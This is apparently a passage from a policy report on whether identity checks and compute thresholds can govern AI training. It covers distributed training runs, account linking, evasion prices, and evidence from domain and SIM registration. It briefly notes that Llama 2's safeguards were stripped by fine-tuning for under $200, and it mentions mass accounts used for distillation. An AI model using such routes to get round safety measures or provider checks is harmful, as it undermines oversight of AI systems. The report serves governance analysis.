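*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such training run by computing power. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with about 17 active at any one time. Software scored each contribution and left out those that looked careless or copied. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

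Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. INTELLECT-1 answered only 32.7% correctly, not much better than guessing. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024 but a bit dated by 2026.

Nobody on a free trial could have afforded the run. Each participant needed a machine that costs about $50 an hour, so a $300 trial credit would have lasted six hours. At that price the whole run would cost about $1.7 million, which five startup awards of $350,000 could cover. Somebody splitting a job is therefore more likely to target startup programs than ordinary trials. Applicants to these programs have to describe a company, and the provider can ask for proof before granting such a large sum.

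Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but received very little training. Cruz's team stopped it after about two days to save money. By then it had used fewer FLOP than the weekend hobbyist uses in a year, and its chips had cost about $3,000 to rent. The run shows that 48 separate chips can train slices of a very large model together, but not that they could finish training one. A parameter count does not show how much training a model received, so the company 0G's favourable comparison of its 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX with Covenant-72B needs the same caution.

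Pluralis-8B comes closest to a training job split among many small participants. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) trained it over 40 days, mostly on consumer chips run by people who could leave at any time. The system handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures, or about 30 changes a day. The hypothetical job with 700,000 trials would have 7,700 arrivals a day. In an earlier run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer chips to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

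All of these runs are small by current standards. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP and less than a fifth of the computing planned for Marin. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes Marin as a research project running on computing donated by a charitable foundation.

The gap between internet training runs and the leading models could close. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubted that developers using this method could gather enough chips this decade, and the runs published in 2026 appear to have fallen behind the trend. Covenant-72B's total, for example, is within the range Epoch AI had already given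 for the largest runs of 2025.

### What the runs mean for thresholds

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were open to anyone with suitable hardware, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard. But somebody splitting a job to avoid an identity check would have to work in secret. No case of this is publicly known, and Kryś and colleagues say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it, even though the new methods make it much more feasible.

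*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing threshold, but that the cost rises steeply towards 10^26 FLOP. Its calculations are for a wealthy developer that buys its own chips. They show that thresholds need enforcement, but not that anyone could do the same through rented accounts, where the provider can see and stop the usage.

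Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about decentralized training are exaggerated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several locations. A government could watch those companies' purchases, and the ones that rent out chips already know who their large customers are.

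According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that controlling it would mean controlling all the world's connected computers, which is unrealistic at best. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

The two sides are partly talking about different sizes of model. Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing at 10^26 FLOP, where the chips alone cost hundreds of millions of dollars to rent. Mueller's is stronger at 10^23 or 10^24, because groups with modest budgets have already trained models of about that size on borrowed machines. A government that repeatedly lowered its threshold to keep up with better training methods would gradually move from the range where Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing to the range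 where Mueller's is stronger.

### Work that divides more easily

The obstacles described so far apply mainly to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Other kinds of AI work need less communication between machines, and some need none.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model, often needs only one account. Removing the safeguards from Llama 2 by fine-tuning took one GPU and less than $200, so the work did not need to be split across accounts.

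Generating training data is easy to divide. A developer can have thousands of copies of a model write practice problems or worked answers independently. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that this work is easier to spread across sites than pre-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Only the adjustment needs closely connected chips. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to produce attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the chips that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether using scattered machines was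 the cause.

The work of running a finished model can be split across accounts just as well, because each copy can answer different questions. Each account has to pay for a machine with enough memory to hold the model, but it doesn't need a fast link to the others. Somebody with a hundred accounts could run a hundred copies, for example to send scams or search for flaws in software.

Small accounts are therefore more useful for running and adapting models than for building new ones. A threshold based on pre-training would miss most of this activity, even if nobody split the work across accounts. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of development, more of the work that produces a leading model will be easy to split. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect was very uncertain because people did not yet understand the new methods well.

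### How one provider can link accounts

Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. They think most providers already do some of this to enforce their terms of service. The simplest clues are sign-up and billing details that several accounts share, such as a card, a device or an internet address.

Training leaves another clue, because the chips have to exchange data. Unrelated hobbyists rarely have reason to send large amounts of data between their accounts. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a provider could look at how much data a group of chips sends and where it goes. If all the accounts are with the same provider, it can see where the traffic starts and ends without reading the contents.

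Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell from billing records and basic hardware measurements whether a job is a large training run. Once a provider has linked the accounts, it only has to add up their GPU-hours and compare the total with a threshold. But Heim and colleagues say that making such methods hard to fool is still an unsolved problem.

The PurpleUrchin group opened more than 100,000 accounts on Heroku alone, which is a reason for caution about existing practice. But each account used very little, and Heroku was giving away ordinary computing. Providers have more reason to watch GPUs, which are scarce and expensive, and they can review an account when its holder requests a quota.

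Linked accounts can have an innocent explanation. Two hundred students on the same course may sign up in the same week from one university network and run the same exercise at the same time. If a provider suspended every such group, most of those suspended would be classes, so it also needs to consider how much computing power the accounts use in total. A few hundred students training small models would together stay far below any threshold meant for leading models.

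### Why several providers see less

When a customer splits a training job across several cloud providers, each provider sees only part of it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer uses 40% of that amount with each of three providers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the first warning comes at 50%, so none of the three would get one, although the customer has used 120% of the threshold. Each provider could see data going to an outside address but might not know that the address belonged to another part of the same job.

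Kryś and colleagues accept that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Heim and Pilz also rely on sharing, as part of a government program. But American competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the Department of Commerce work with the competition authorities on guidance. They are somewhat encouraged by those authorities' earlier statement that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The same may not be true of sharing a list of customers and how much computing each one buys, which is more commercially sensitive than a list of malicious internet addresses.

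Egan and Heim propose addressing the separate problem of privacy with a technique called private set intersection. Two providers each encode their customer lists, and a calculation on the encoded lists reveals only the customers they share. The providers could then add up those customers' usage.

Two providers can add up a customer's usage only if they can tell that it is the same customer. Two email addresses or two payment cards won't match, even if one person holds both. A verified identity number would match much more reliably, and this is probably the best argument for document checks based on the risk of splitting. It applies to customers who use a substantial share of the threshold with each provider, because the combined total matters only when someone rents a great deal of computing, so it gives little reason to collect the passport of a student who uses 50 GPU-hours.

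Every provider would also have to take part. A customer could rent some of the computing power from a company in a country with no such rule, and American providers couldn't detect this by sharing information with each other. They also couldn't detect chips that people own themselves, like most of those that trained Pluralis-8B.

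## Whether identity checks stop people who want to evade them

A verified identity number helps providers link one person's accounts only if that person can't easily get a second identity, and some people always can. How well a check deters abusers therefore depends on how much it adds to the price of an extra account, because they will keep opening accounts as long as each one brings in more than it costs.

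A check deters abusers when passing it costs more than an account is worth to them. That cost includes failed attempts, so if each attempt costs $1 and one in four succeeds, a working account costs $4 on average.

The yield depends on what the abuser wants the account for. The PurpleUrchin miners earned about a dollar for every $750 of computing, so a $300 trial credit would be worth about 40 cents to them. It could be worth up to $300 to somebody who would otherwise pay for the same computing. The table compares these yields with checks that cost 26 cents, $5 and $100 to pass. The first two are close to real prices for phone checks in the United States and Japan, and the third is an assumed price for a document check.

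| Use of the account | Most it could be worth | 26-cent check | $5 check | $100 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on a $300 trial credit | $0.40 | Does not deter | Deters | Deters |
| Avoiding a $300 computing bill | $300 | Does not deter | Does not deter | Does not deter |
| Mining on a $350,000 startup credit | $465 | Does not deter | Does not deter | Does not deter |
| Avoiding a $350,000 computing bill | $350,000 | Does not deter | Does not deter | Does not deter |

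Miners on free trials are easy to deter, but even a strict document check would not protect a large startup award, because a fraudster would be willing to pay $100 to get one. A founder's passport doesn't show whether the company exists and does what it says, so the provider has to find that out separately.

An account with an AI developer is harder to value because it may come with no free credit. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. An extra $100 per account would have added $2.4 million to the total cost, or about 15 cents per exchange. That would probably ruin a reseller who competes on price, but a company hoping to save months of research might still pay it.

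It would also have a reason to use fewer accounts and use each one more heavily, which would make them easier to spot. Monitoring also reduces what each abusive account yields. If a provider closes these accounts after a day instead of a month, a cheaper check is enough to deter abuse.

### What a fake account costs

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues measured the price of passing a phone check by buying 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from sellers of fake accounts over ten months. With Google's help, they also studied a random sample of 300,000 more. Their paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), found that sellers had undermined the check by using free internet phone numbers. Account prices fell by 30% to 40% until Google began to penalise the phone carriers that abusers used most.

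The slides *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list email accounts with no phone check at $5 to $8 per thousand. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much, but that is still only 5 to 80 cents each.

A newer index from the University of Cambridge tracks what sellers charge to receive the verification text that a website sends to a new user. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and uses four of them at a time to calculate prices.

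Average prices for the year to July 2025 differed greatly between countries, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country where the phone number is registered | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Russia also requires SIM card buyers to show identification, yet it has the lowest price in the table, so an identity rule doesn't guarantee that phone numbers will be expensive. The price of the card and whether shops enforce the rule may matter more.

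The advertised price can also understate the cost of a working verification, because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refunds, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since many platforms block the cheap virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk. A provider can therefore make its phone check more expensive to evade by restricting which types of number it accepts, without asking honest customers for anything more.

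These prices cover only a text message, and a cloud account usually needs a payment card as well. The index's average of 12 cents for Amazon is for the shop, not AWS, and nobody appears to have published a comparable index for cloud accounts. A miner could make 40 cents from a $300 trial, which is more than the 26 cents a text message costs in the United States but only about a twelfth of the Japanese price. A phone check alone might therefore not deter miners in the United States, though it probably would in Japan.

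### Forged documents and AI-made faces

Forged documents can be cheap as well. In August 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI and Dutch police had shut down a marketplace that sold forged identity documents for as little as $9. The FBI linked about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds to the marketplace. Even at $50 per sale, that would be well over 100,000 sales.

The $9 is the price of a document, not a verified account. If the provider only looks at an uploaded picture, the check may add little more than that to an abuser's costs. If the provider also compares the details with a government register and the photograph with a live face, an abuser has to pay for more than a picture, and more attempts will fail.

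AI has made face checks easier to fool. Hong Kong police said in 2023 that a gang had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and 54 bank accounts, and had tricked facial recognition with AI-made faces at least 20 times. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned banks that reports of suspected AI-made media had been rising since 2023, and that many described altered or invented identity documents.

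Neither case gives the rate at which forgeries succeed. Banks report the attempts they notice, so a rise in reports could mean that more criminals are trying, that banks are catching more of them, or both. Companies that sell identity checks publish many alarming percentages, but these come from their own customers' traffic, and the companies make more money when people are alarmed.

The Hong Kong case suggests how heavily one identity can be reused, since eight cards produced 54 bank applications, or nearly seven per card. An abuser needs a new identity for every account with a provider that accepts each identity only once. If nobody checks for reuse, one identity can open many accounts, which lowers the cost of each. A cloud company that collects documents but doesn't look for repeats would therefore pay for a strict check that deters abusers no more than a weak one.

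### Spam moved from China to Russia

Prices show how much an identity check costs an abuser, but not whether abuse falls after a government requires the check. Sales of domain names (website addresses) offer better evidence, because several countries tightened their identity rules for them while researchers were counting the abuse.

For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a domain name ending in .cn for one yuan, about 15 US cents. Spammers bought them in bulk because they constantly need new names to stay ahead of filters. On December 14, 2009, the Chinese registry for .cn names began to require paper documents. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that applicants had to submit a written form with a business licence and an identity card, and that private individuals could no longer register.

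Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the domain names that appeared in spam from November 2009 to March 2010. They drew on three collections of spam and a widely used blocklist, and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 sampled names. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. They kept using stockpiled .cn names in messages for another six weeks, then switched within a week to .ru, Russia's domain. By mid-January they were registering as many new .ru names as they once had .cn names, and the total volume of spam was unchanged.

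The rule reduced spammers' use of .cn names but did not help people who receive spam. The effect of document checks is also hard to separate from that of price, because the minimum price of a .cn name rose to 69 yuan, about $10, at around the same time. For a spammer registering a thousand names, the total would have risen from $150 to about $10,000, which could have deterred them even without document checks. Some of the fall came before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers knew about it in advance.

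From April 1, 2010, Russia also required applicants for a .ru name to provide a copy of a passport or company papers. Gary Warner, who studied spam at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Krebs on Security that he looked forward to seeing the Russian numbers fall as the Chinese ones had, but they don't seem to have fallen. Network Computing reported that M86 Security, a company that filters email, had seen little effect on spam registrations, with about 5,800 new spam-related names in a month at just two Russian sellers. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that in August a third of the different domain names M86 found in spam still ended in .ru.

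China and Russia asked for documents within four months of each other and got very different results. The price and the ban on individuals may have driven spammers out of China more than the paperwork did, or Russian sellers may not have looked closely at the copies.

### Denmark's fake shops

Denmark's check was much more successful. In November 2017 an analysis for DIFO, the organisation responsible for the .dk domain, found 3,075 suspected scam shops, or 6.73% of all active web shops with a .dk name. Most sold counterfeit goods. DIFO then tightened its identity checks, and by the end of March 2018 the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03%, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. After DIFO tightened the checks on foreign customers again, about 50 remained, 98% fewer than in November 2017, according to its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

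Danish customers had to log in with NemID, the national digital identity they also used for banking. Foreigners went through a stepped check, described in DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018). DIFO scored each applicant using outside lists of known abuse and patterns from more than 2,000 earlier seizures. It approved those with no sign of risk straight away. Low-risk applicants could use their domain name immediately but had to prove who they were within 30 days, and high-risk applicants had to do so before they could use it.

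DIFO also applied the check to existing customers, which explains why the fall was so fast. By June 2018 it had removed 3,816 names because their holders hadn't proved their identity. It mentions rejecting documents in only four cases, so hardly any scammers seem to have tried forgery, apparently because a .dk name wasn't worth the trouble.

The figures come from a study that DIFO commissioned, which had no comparison group. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale compared six European registration systems and judged Denmark's the hardest for a fake shop to pass, but it relied on DIFO's figures for the effect of the checks. *We work for safety on the internet*, a later account by the Danish registry Punktum dk, reports no significant problem with fraudulent shops since then, which suggests that the improvement lasted.

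DIFO did not measure whether the shops reopened under other domain endings, and it acknowledged in its presentation that removing a domain name doesn't stop anybody from producing counterfeits. Some shops probably moved, but Danish shoppers may trust a .dk address more than an unfamiliar one, which would make it useful to a scammer. Spammers had no similar reason to prefer .cn.

The Netherlands removed fake shops without checking anyone's identity. Giovane Moura, a researcher at the Dutch registry, describes two studies in which software identified suspicious .nl shops and the companies that had sold the domain names took down 4,455 of them. One detection tool stopped working when the counterfeiters dropped brand names from their page titles. Another used patterns in how they registered domain names, which they found harder to change. This shows that detection can remove shops on a similar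 scale, although the Danish figures count the shops that remained rather than those removed, as the Dutch figures do.

### What abusers look for in a seller

The Chinese and Danish cases each follow one country over time. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) instead compared many domain sellers over a single period. They collected 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) between August 2023 and January 2024, and looked for features shared by the sellers and domain endings that the criminals preferred.

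| Feature of the seller or domain ending | Difference in malicious names |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Working email or phone number checked before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Payment by bank transfer accepted | 74% fewer |
| Payment by cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Software can open accounts or register names | 401% more |

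A simple contact check did at least as well as the restrictions, though the two aren't directly comparable. The restrictions combine 14 rules, from proof of identity to limits on the buyer's region or profession, so the 63% figure doesn't isolate the effect of document checks.

These are also correlations. The same analysis found 81% fewer malicious names where sellers gave away free security certificates, which seem unlikely to put off a phisher. Sellers that offer them probably differ from the rest in ways the study didn't measure, and the same could be true of sellers that check phone numbers. When Nosyk and colleagues compared malicious names with about 15,400 ordinary ones, restrictions were associated with only 19% lower odds that a name was malicious. Part of the larger difference may therefore arise because restrictions also put off honest buyers.

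The results on price are consistent with the Chinese case. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names and oversaw the study, reports in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and ordinary domains $8.62.

The large figure for automation should interest cloud companies, which are starting to let AI agents open accounts. Each sign-up takes an abuser time, and software can cut that time to almost nothing. A provider could let agents open accounts for customers it already knows but require new customers to complete at least one step in person.

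### SIM cards and crime

Many governments require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to show identification, usually to reduce fraud, extortion or kidnapping. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, says in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* that there is no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime. Its members pay for the registers, so it has a reason to be sceptical. But the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute with no such financial interest, says the same in *Why millions of Africans are right to resist mobile SIM card registration*.

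Critics usually cite Mexico, which started a phone register in 2009 and scrapped it in 2012. While it ran, extortion rose by 40% and kidnapping by 8%, according to the Mexican digital-rights group R3D. Lincoln Daily News' *Kidnap capital Mexico eyes biometric phone registry* reports that many of the extortion calls came from inside prisons. Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, and crime might have risen even more without the register, so the figures show that the register didn't solve the problem, but not that it made things worse.

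Mexico is now trying again with a new compulsory register. People had linked 107.8 million mobile lines to it by December 5, 2026, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). The deadline is now December 31, and Diario de Yucatán's *Registro celular* (2026) attributes the extension to low participation. It is too early to look for an effect on crime.

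The best evidence that identity checks work comes from Mozambique. Telecoms fraud there fell by 64% in 2025, to 195,045 cases, and the regulator mostly credits a new registration process, according to Telecompaper's *Mozambican telecom fraud drops 64% in 2025*. Subscribers have to register in person with their face and fingerprints, which are much harder to fake than a photocopy. However, the regulator was judging its own program, and one year's fall without a comparison could have other causes. In Nigeria, which also links SIM cards to a national identity, the policy's author could cite three kidnapping investigations in which the register had helped (Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals*).

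Registration also creates work for people willing to lend their names. Singapore has strict rules on SIM cards, but in August 2026 its police arrested 20 people and investigated 42 others on suspicion of registering cards for illicit use, according to the Singapore Police Force's *62 Persons Investigated For Suspected Involvement In Registering Sim Cards* (2026). AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026) reports that the operation took two and a half weeks. The arrests show that the rule hasn't eliminated the trade, but it can still raise prices, because people who lend their names now risk arrest and will want more money.

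### The VPN companies that left India

India's 2022 directions also applied to VPN companies, which sell privacy and didn't want to record their customers' names. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN all removed their physical servers from the country that year. ExpressVPN and Surfshark still offered customers an Indian internet address through servers abroad, which in ExpressVPN's case were in Singapore and Britain.

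There appears to be no published count of online abuse in India before and after the change, so we can't tell from this case whether crime fell. It does show that companies, as well as their customers, can leave. India wanted more information about who was using these services, but the machines ended up outside its territory. A small host that rents a few servers could leave just as easily, while a general cloud company couldn't, because it has data centres and large business customers to keep.

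### Stealing a verified customer's account

An abuser who can't pass an identity check can use the account of someone who has. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of websites that sell accounts, found AWS accounts for sale, as well as social media accounts advertised as having already passed China's real-name check. The buyer doesn't need to forge anything, because the name on the account belongs to a real person, who may have sold the account or may not know it was taken.

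Stolen accounts limit what any sign-up check can achieve. If a check raises the price of a false account to $100 but a stolen one costs $20, the abuser will buy the stolen one. Nosyk and colleagues warn of a similar shift with domain names. If every seller adopted strict checks, they write, criminals might turn to identity theft or break into legitimate websites.

A stolen cloud account can also be more useful than a new one. It comes with a working card, a payment history and perhaps a GPU quota that took the owner months to build up. Storm-0539, a gift-card fraud group, used both free trials and cloud accounts it had broken into. Sysdig reported in 2024 that attackers were using stolen cloud logins to run AI models at the owners' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, far more than any free trial is worth.

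If a cryptocurrency miner breaks into a student's paid account instead of opening a new one, the cost falls on the student instead of the provider, and the student may have to dispute the bill. Stricter checks on new accounts could therefore leave honest customers worse off unless the provider also protects existing accounts, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and turning on spending limits by default.

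### Providers that ask nothing

Abusers can also move elsewhere, as the spammers did in 2010. Some hosting companies advertise that they ask no questions and ignore complaints. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian host that it accused of renting servers to ransomware and data-theft gangs. By November it had sanctioned more companies and people for helping the host keep operating under other names.

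How many abusers leave depends on how easily they can replace what they lose. Ordinary computing is easy to replace, since thousands of companies rent out small servers and a miner or spammer doesn't care where they are. Large groups of the newest AI chips are much harder to find because few companies have them. Access to a particular AI model is even harder to replace because only its developer and a few approved platforms sell it, although the resellers in the Anthropic case found ways around that restriction.

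Renting a server in Moscow doesn't give a hacker an American internet address, but a foreign reseller can still supply one. A check that applied only to American companies' direct customers would push some hackers towards those resellers, and the American provider would have verified the reseller's identity instead of the hacker's.

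## What checks cost honest users and small providers

Honest customers have to pass an identity check with their own document, phone and face, while an abuser can buy a forged or stolen identity. Some people have no document, and others have a valid one that the software rejects. Those who pass leave a record that somebody could leak or misuse. The provider pays for the checks and loses any customer who gives up.

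### People without a document or a card

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, which leaves at most about 400 million adults. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an identity document, and in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In 12 developing economies, men are significantly more likely than women to have an identity document, and in Niger the gap is 20 percentage points.

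Few of these people would rent servers even if nobody asked for a document, so the figures overstate how many would lose access to the cloud. A lighter check, such as a code sent by text message, may also exclude many of them, since about 41% of adults without an identity document say they can't buy a SIM card.

A card check probably excludes more people than a document check. World Bank data republished by eTrade for all show that 79% of adults worldwide, and 75% in low- and middle-income countries, have an account with a bank or a mobile money service. About 1.3 billion adults have neither, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*. The number without a usable card must be higher, because a mobile money account may not come with one.

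In those low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an identity document. A student in Nairobi with a national identity card and a mobile money account might find a document check easier to pass than a payment card check. A provider that accepted either would exclude fewer people than one that required a payment card. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required both payment details and a verified identity from foreign customers.

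A check that includes a selfie needs a decent camera. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) reports that 86% of adults own a mobile phone but only 68% own a smartphone.

Having a document doesn't help if the provider's software can't read it. An earlier US government test of 12 document checkers found that results depended on which American state had issued the card and which phone took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Software that performs poorly on some American licences may well do worse with an identity card from Laos, and foreign customers are the ones the 2024 proposal was meant to verify. A provider that refuses customers with passports from countries under sanctions may also turn away an Iranian student who has lived in Germany for years.

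### Genuine customers who fail

The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested five commercial identity-check products on people using their own phones at home. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 3,991 people who completed all five checks. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie. The software then judged whether the card was real, whether the two faces matched and whether a live person had taken the selfie.

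| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black people and people with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten. The true rejection rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up partway. The group differences are less certain. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, so the margins of error were wide, and three other products came close to the limit for that group without crossing it.

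Fatima and colleagues point out that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since going to an office in person is less convenient and asking only for a name and social security number makes fraud easier. They expect fewer errors where the software can compare a card with the issuing office's records.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the parts of the process separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Face matching had the best results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports a sample of 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten of the 16 systems met the department's minimum standards, but three rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. One of the best systems, from Paravision, rejected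 fewer than one in a thousand.

Checking whether the document was genuine was much harder. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems rejected too many genuine documents. Rejection rates across the seven ranged from 0.6% to more than 97%. The system with the lowest rate accepted 13.8% of the fakes, and the one with the highest still accepted more than 10%. Only one system met the minimum standard for both kinds of error.

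DHS also tested 18 systems meant to tell a live face from a mask or picture. Eight wrongly rejected real people too often, according to the figures in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

A customer has to pass every step, so small error rates add up. Suppose the document step rejects 5% of genuine people, the face match 1% and the test for a live face 5%. If the failures are independent, the three steps together reject 10.7% of genuine people, about the same share as the best product in the GSA test.

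The earlier example of 10,000 new accounts assumed that a document check would drive away 5% of honest users. If 1% of the accounts are abusive, a check as accurate as Marmot would reject about 1,040 of the 9,900 honest customers at the first attempt. Even if it caught all 100 abusers, it would wrongly reject about ten honest customers for each abuser it stopped.

A second attempt would help some of these customers. Someone who took a blurry picture can take another, but if the software can't read a particular licence, it will probably fail again. How much an error harms a customer therefore depends a lot on whether the provider allows another try and has staff who can look at the document themselves.

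### What developers say about OpenAI's check

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring developers who wanted to use some of its newer models to submit an identity document and a selfie, which a contractor called Persona checked. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, contains some of the complaints that followed.

One developer failed OpenAI's identity check at first because the photo of their driving licence was blurry. The link then expired, and every request for a new one returned the same dead link. Support staff at Persona, the company running the check, sent the developer back to OpenAI, which hadn't replied in days. Another developer had bought credit to try the new models but couldn't use it on them. A third blamed an ad blocker for breaking the process. A person could also verify only one organisation every 90 days, which is awkward for a freelancer who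 manages several.

These posts show what kinds of failure happen but not how common they are, since people who pass in two minutes rarely write about it. They also describe what happened to people after they were rejected, which the government tests did not cover because they measured only whether software rejected a genuine person. For several of these developers, having no second chance mattered more than the initial failure.

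### Leaks and linking

Others in the thread objected to the check even if it worked. They didn't want to give a face scan and a government document to a company they had never heard of, and one complained that Persona's privacy policy allowed the company to share personal data with its service providers.

Companies that collect selfies and identity documents sometimes leak them. In July 2025, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, leaked about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that users had submitted for verification. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A passport is harder to replace than a password, and a thief can use one copy many times.

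Governments can have trouble protecting this data too. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, had fully adopted only two of five recommended privacy practices when federal auditors reviewed it, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*. GAO's *Identity Proofing Capabilities* reports that the agency running Login.gov later adopted a data protection policy but had not yet shown that the policy worked.

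The simplest protection is to keep less identity data. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for systems in which outside companies receive and store as little of it as possible. The GSA required the companies in its test to delete everything within 24 hours, but the 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to keep records for at least two years.

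An Oregon law restricts when businesses can scan the magnetic strip or barcode on a driving licence, and victims can sue for at least $1,000. A developer in the OpenAI thread thought this made the check illegal. But the law allows a scan to confirm the identity of somebody who isn't paying in cash, so the developer was probably wrong about the check itself. In such cases the business can't store, sell or share what it reads. A rule for cloud providers could likewise allow identity checks while banning providers from storing, selling or sharing the data.

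Even if a provider deletes the picture of a customer's ID, it can still link a named person to everything they run. Even without a leak, a court order or a dishonest employee can expose who runs a website, which matters most to people with reason to stay anonymous. To protect them, the provider would have to delete the name too, but then the check would be of little use to the police.

A document check adds more to this risk for somebody who signed up with only an email address and a phone number than for a customer who already pays by card. The card customer's bank can usually connect the account to a name.

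### What the 2024 proposal would have cost providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide mainly because the bureau didn't know how many companies sell cloud services. The low figure is about $10,800 a year for each of 25 providers, and the high figure is about $93,500 a year for each of 1,837.

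The bureau expected an employee to spend 20 minutes identifying, verifying and recording each customer. It priced an operations manager's time at about $118 an hour with overheads, so each check would cost about $39. Its high estimate for running the checks is $38,940 per company, enough for roughly 1,000 new customers a year, which may suit a small host. A global provider could easily have a million new foreign customers a year, and checking them all by hand would cost $39 million. The provider would use software instead, which costs less per customer but makes the errors described above.

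Keeping the program up to date costs $39,624 per company in the high estimate, about as much as running it. This assumes three revisions a year, with a manager and a lawyer working on each. The cost hardly depends on the number of customers, so a host with 1,000 customers would pay about $40 for each, while a provider with a million would pay about 4 cents.

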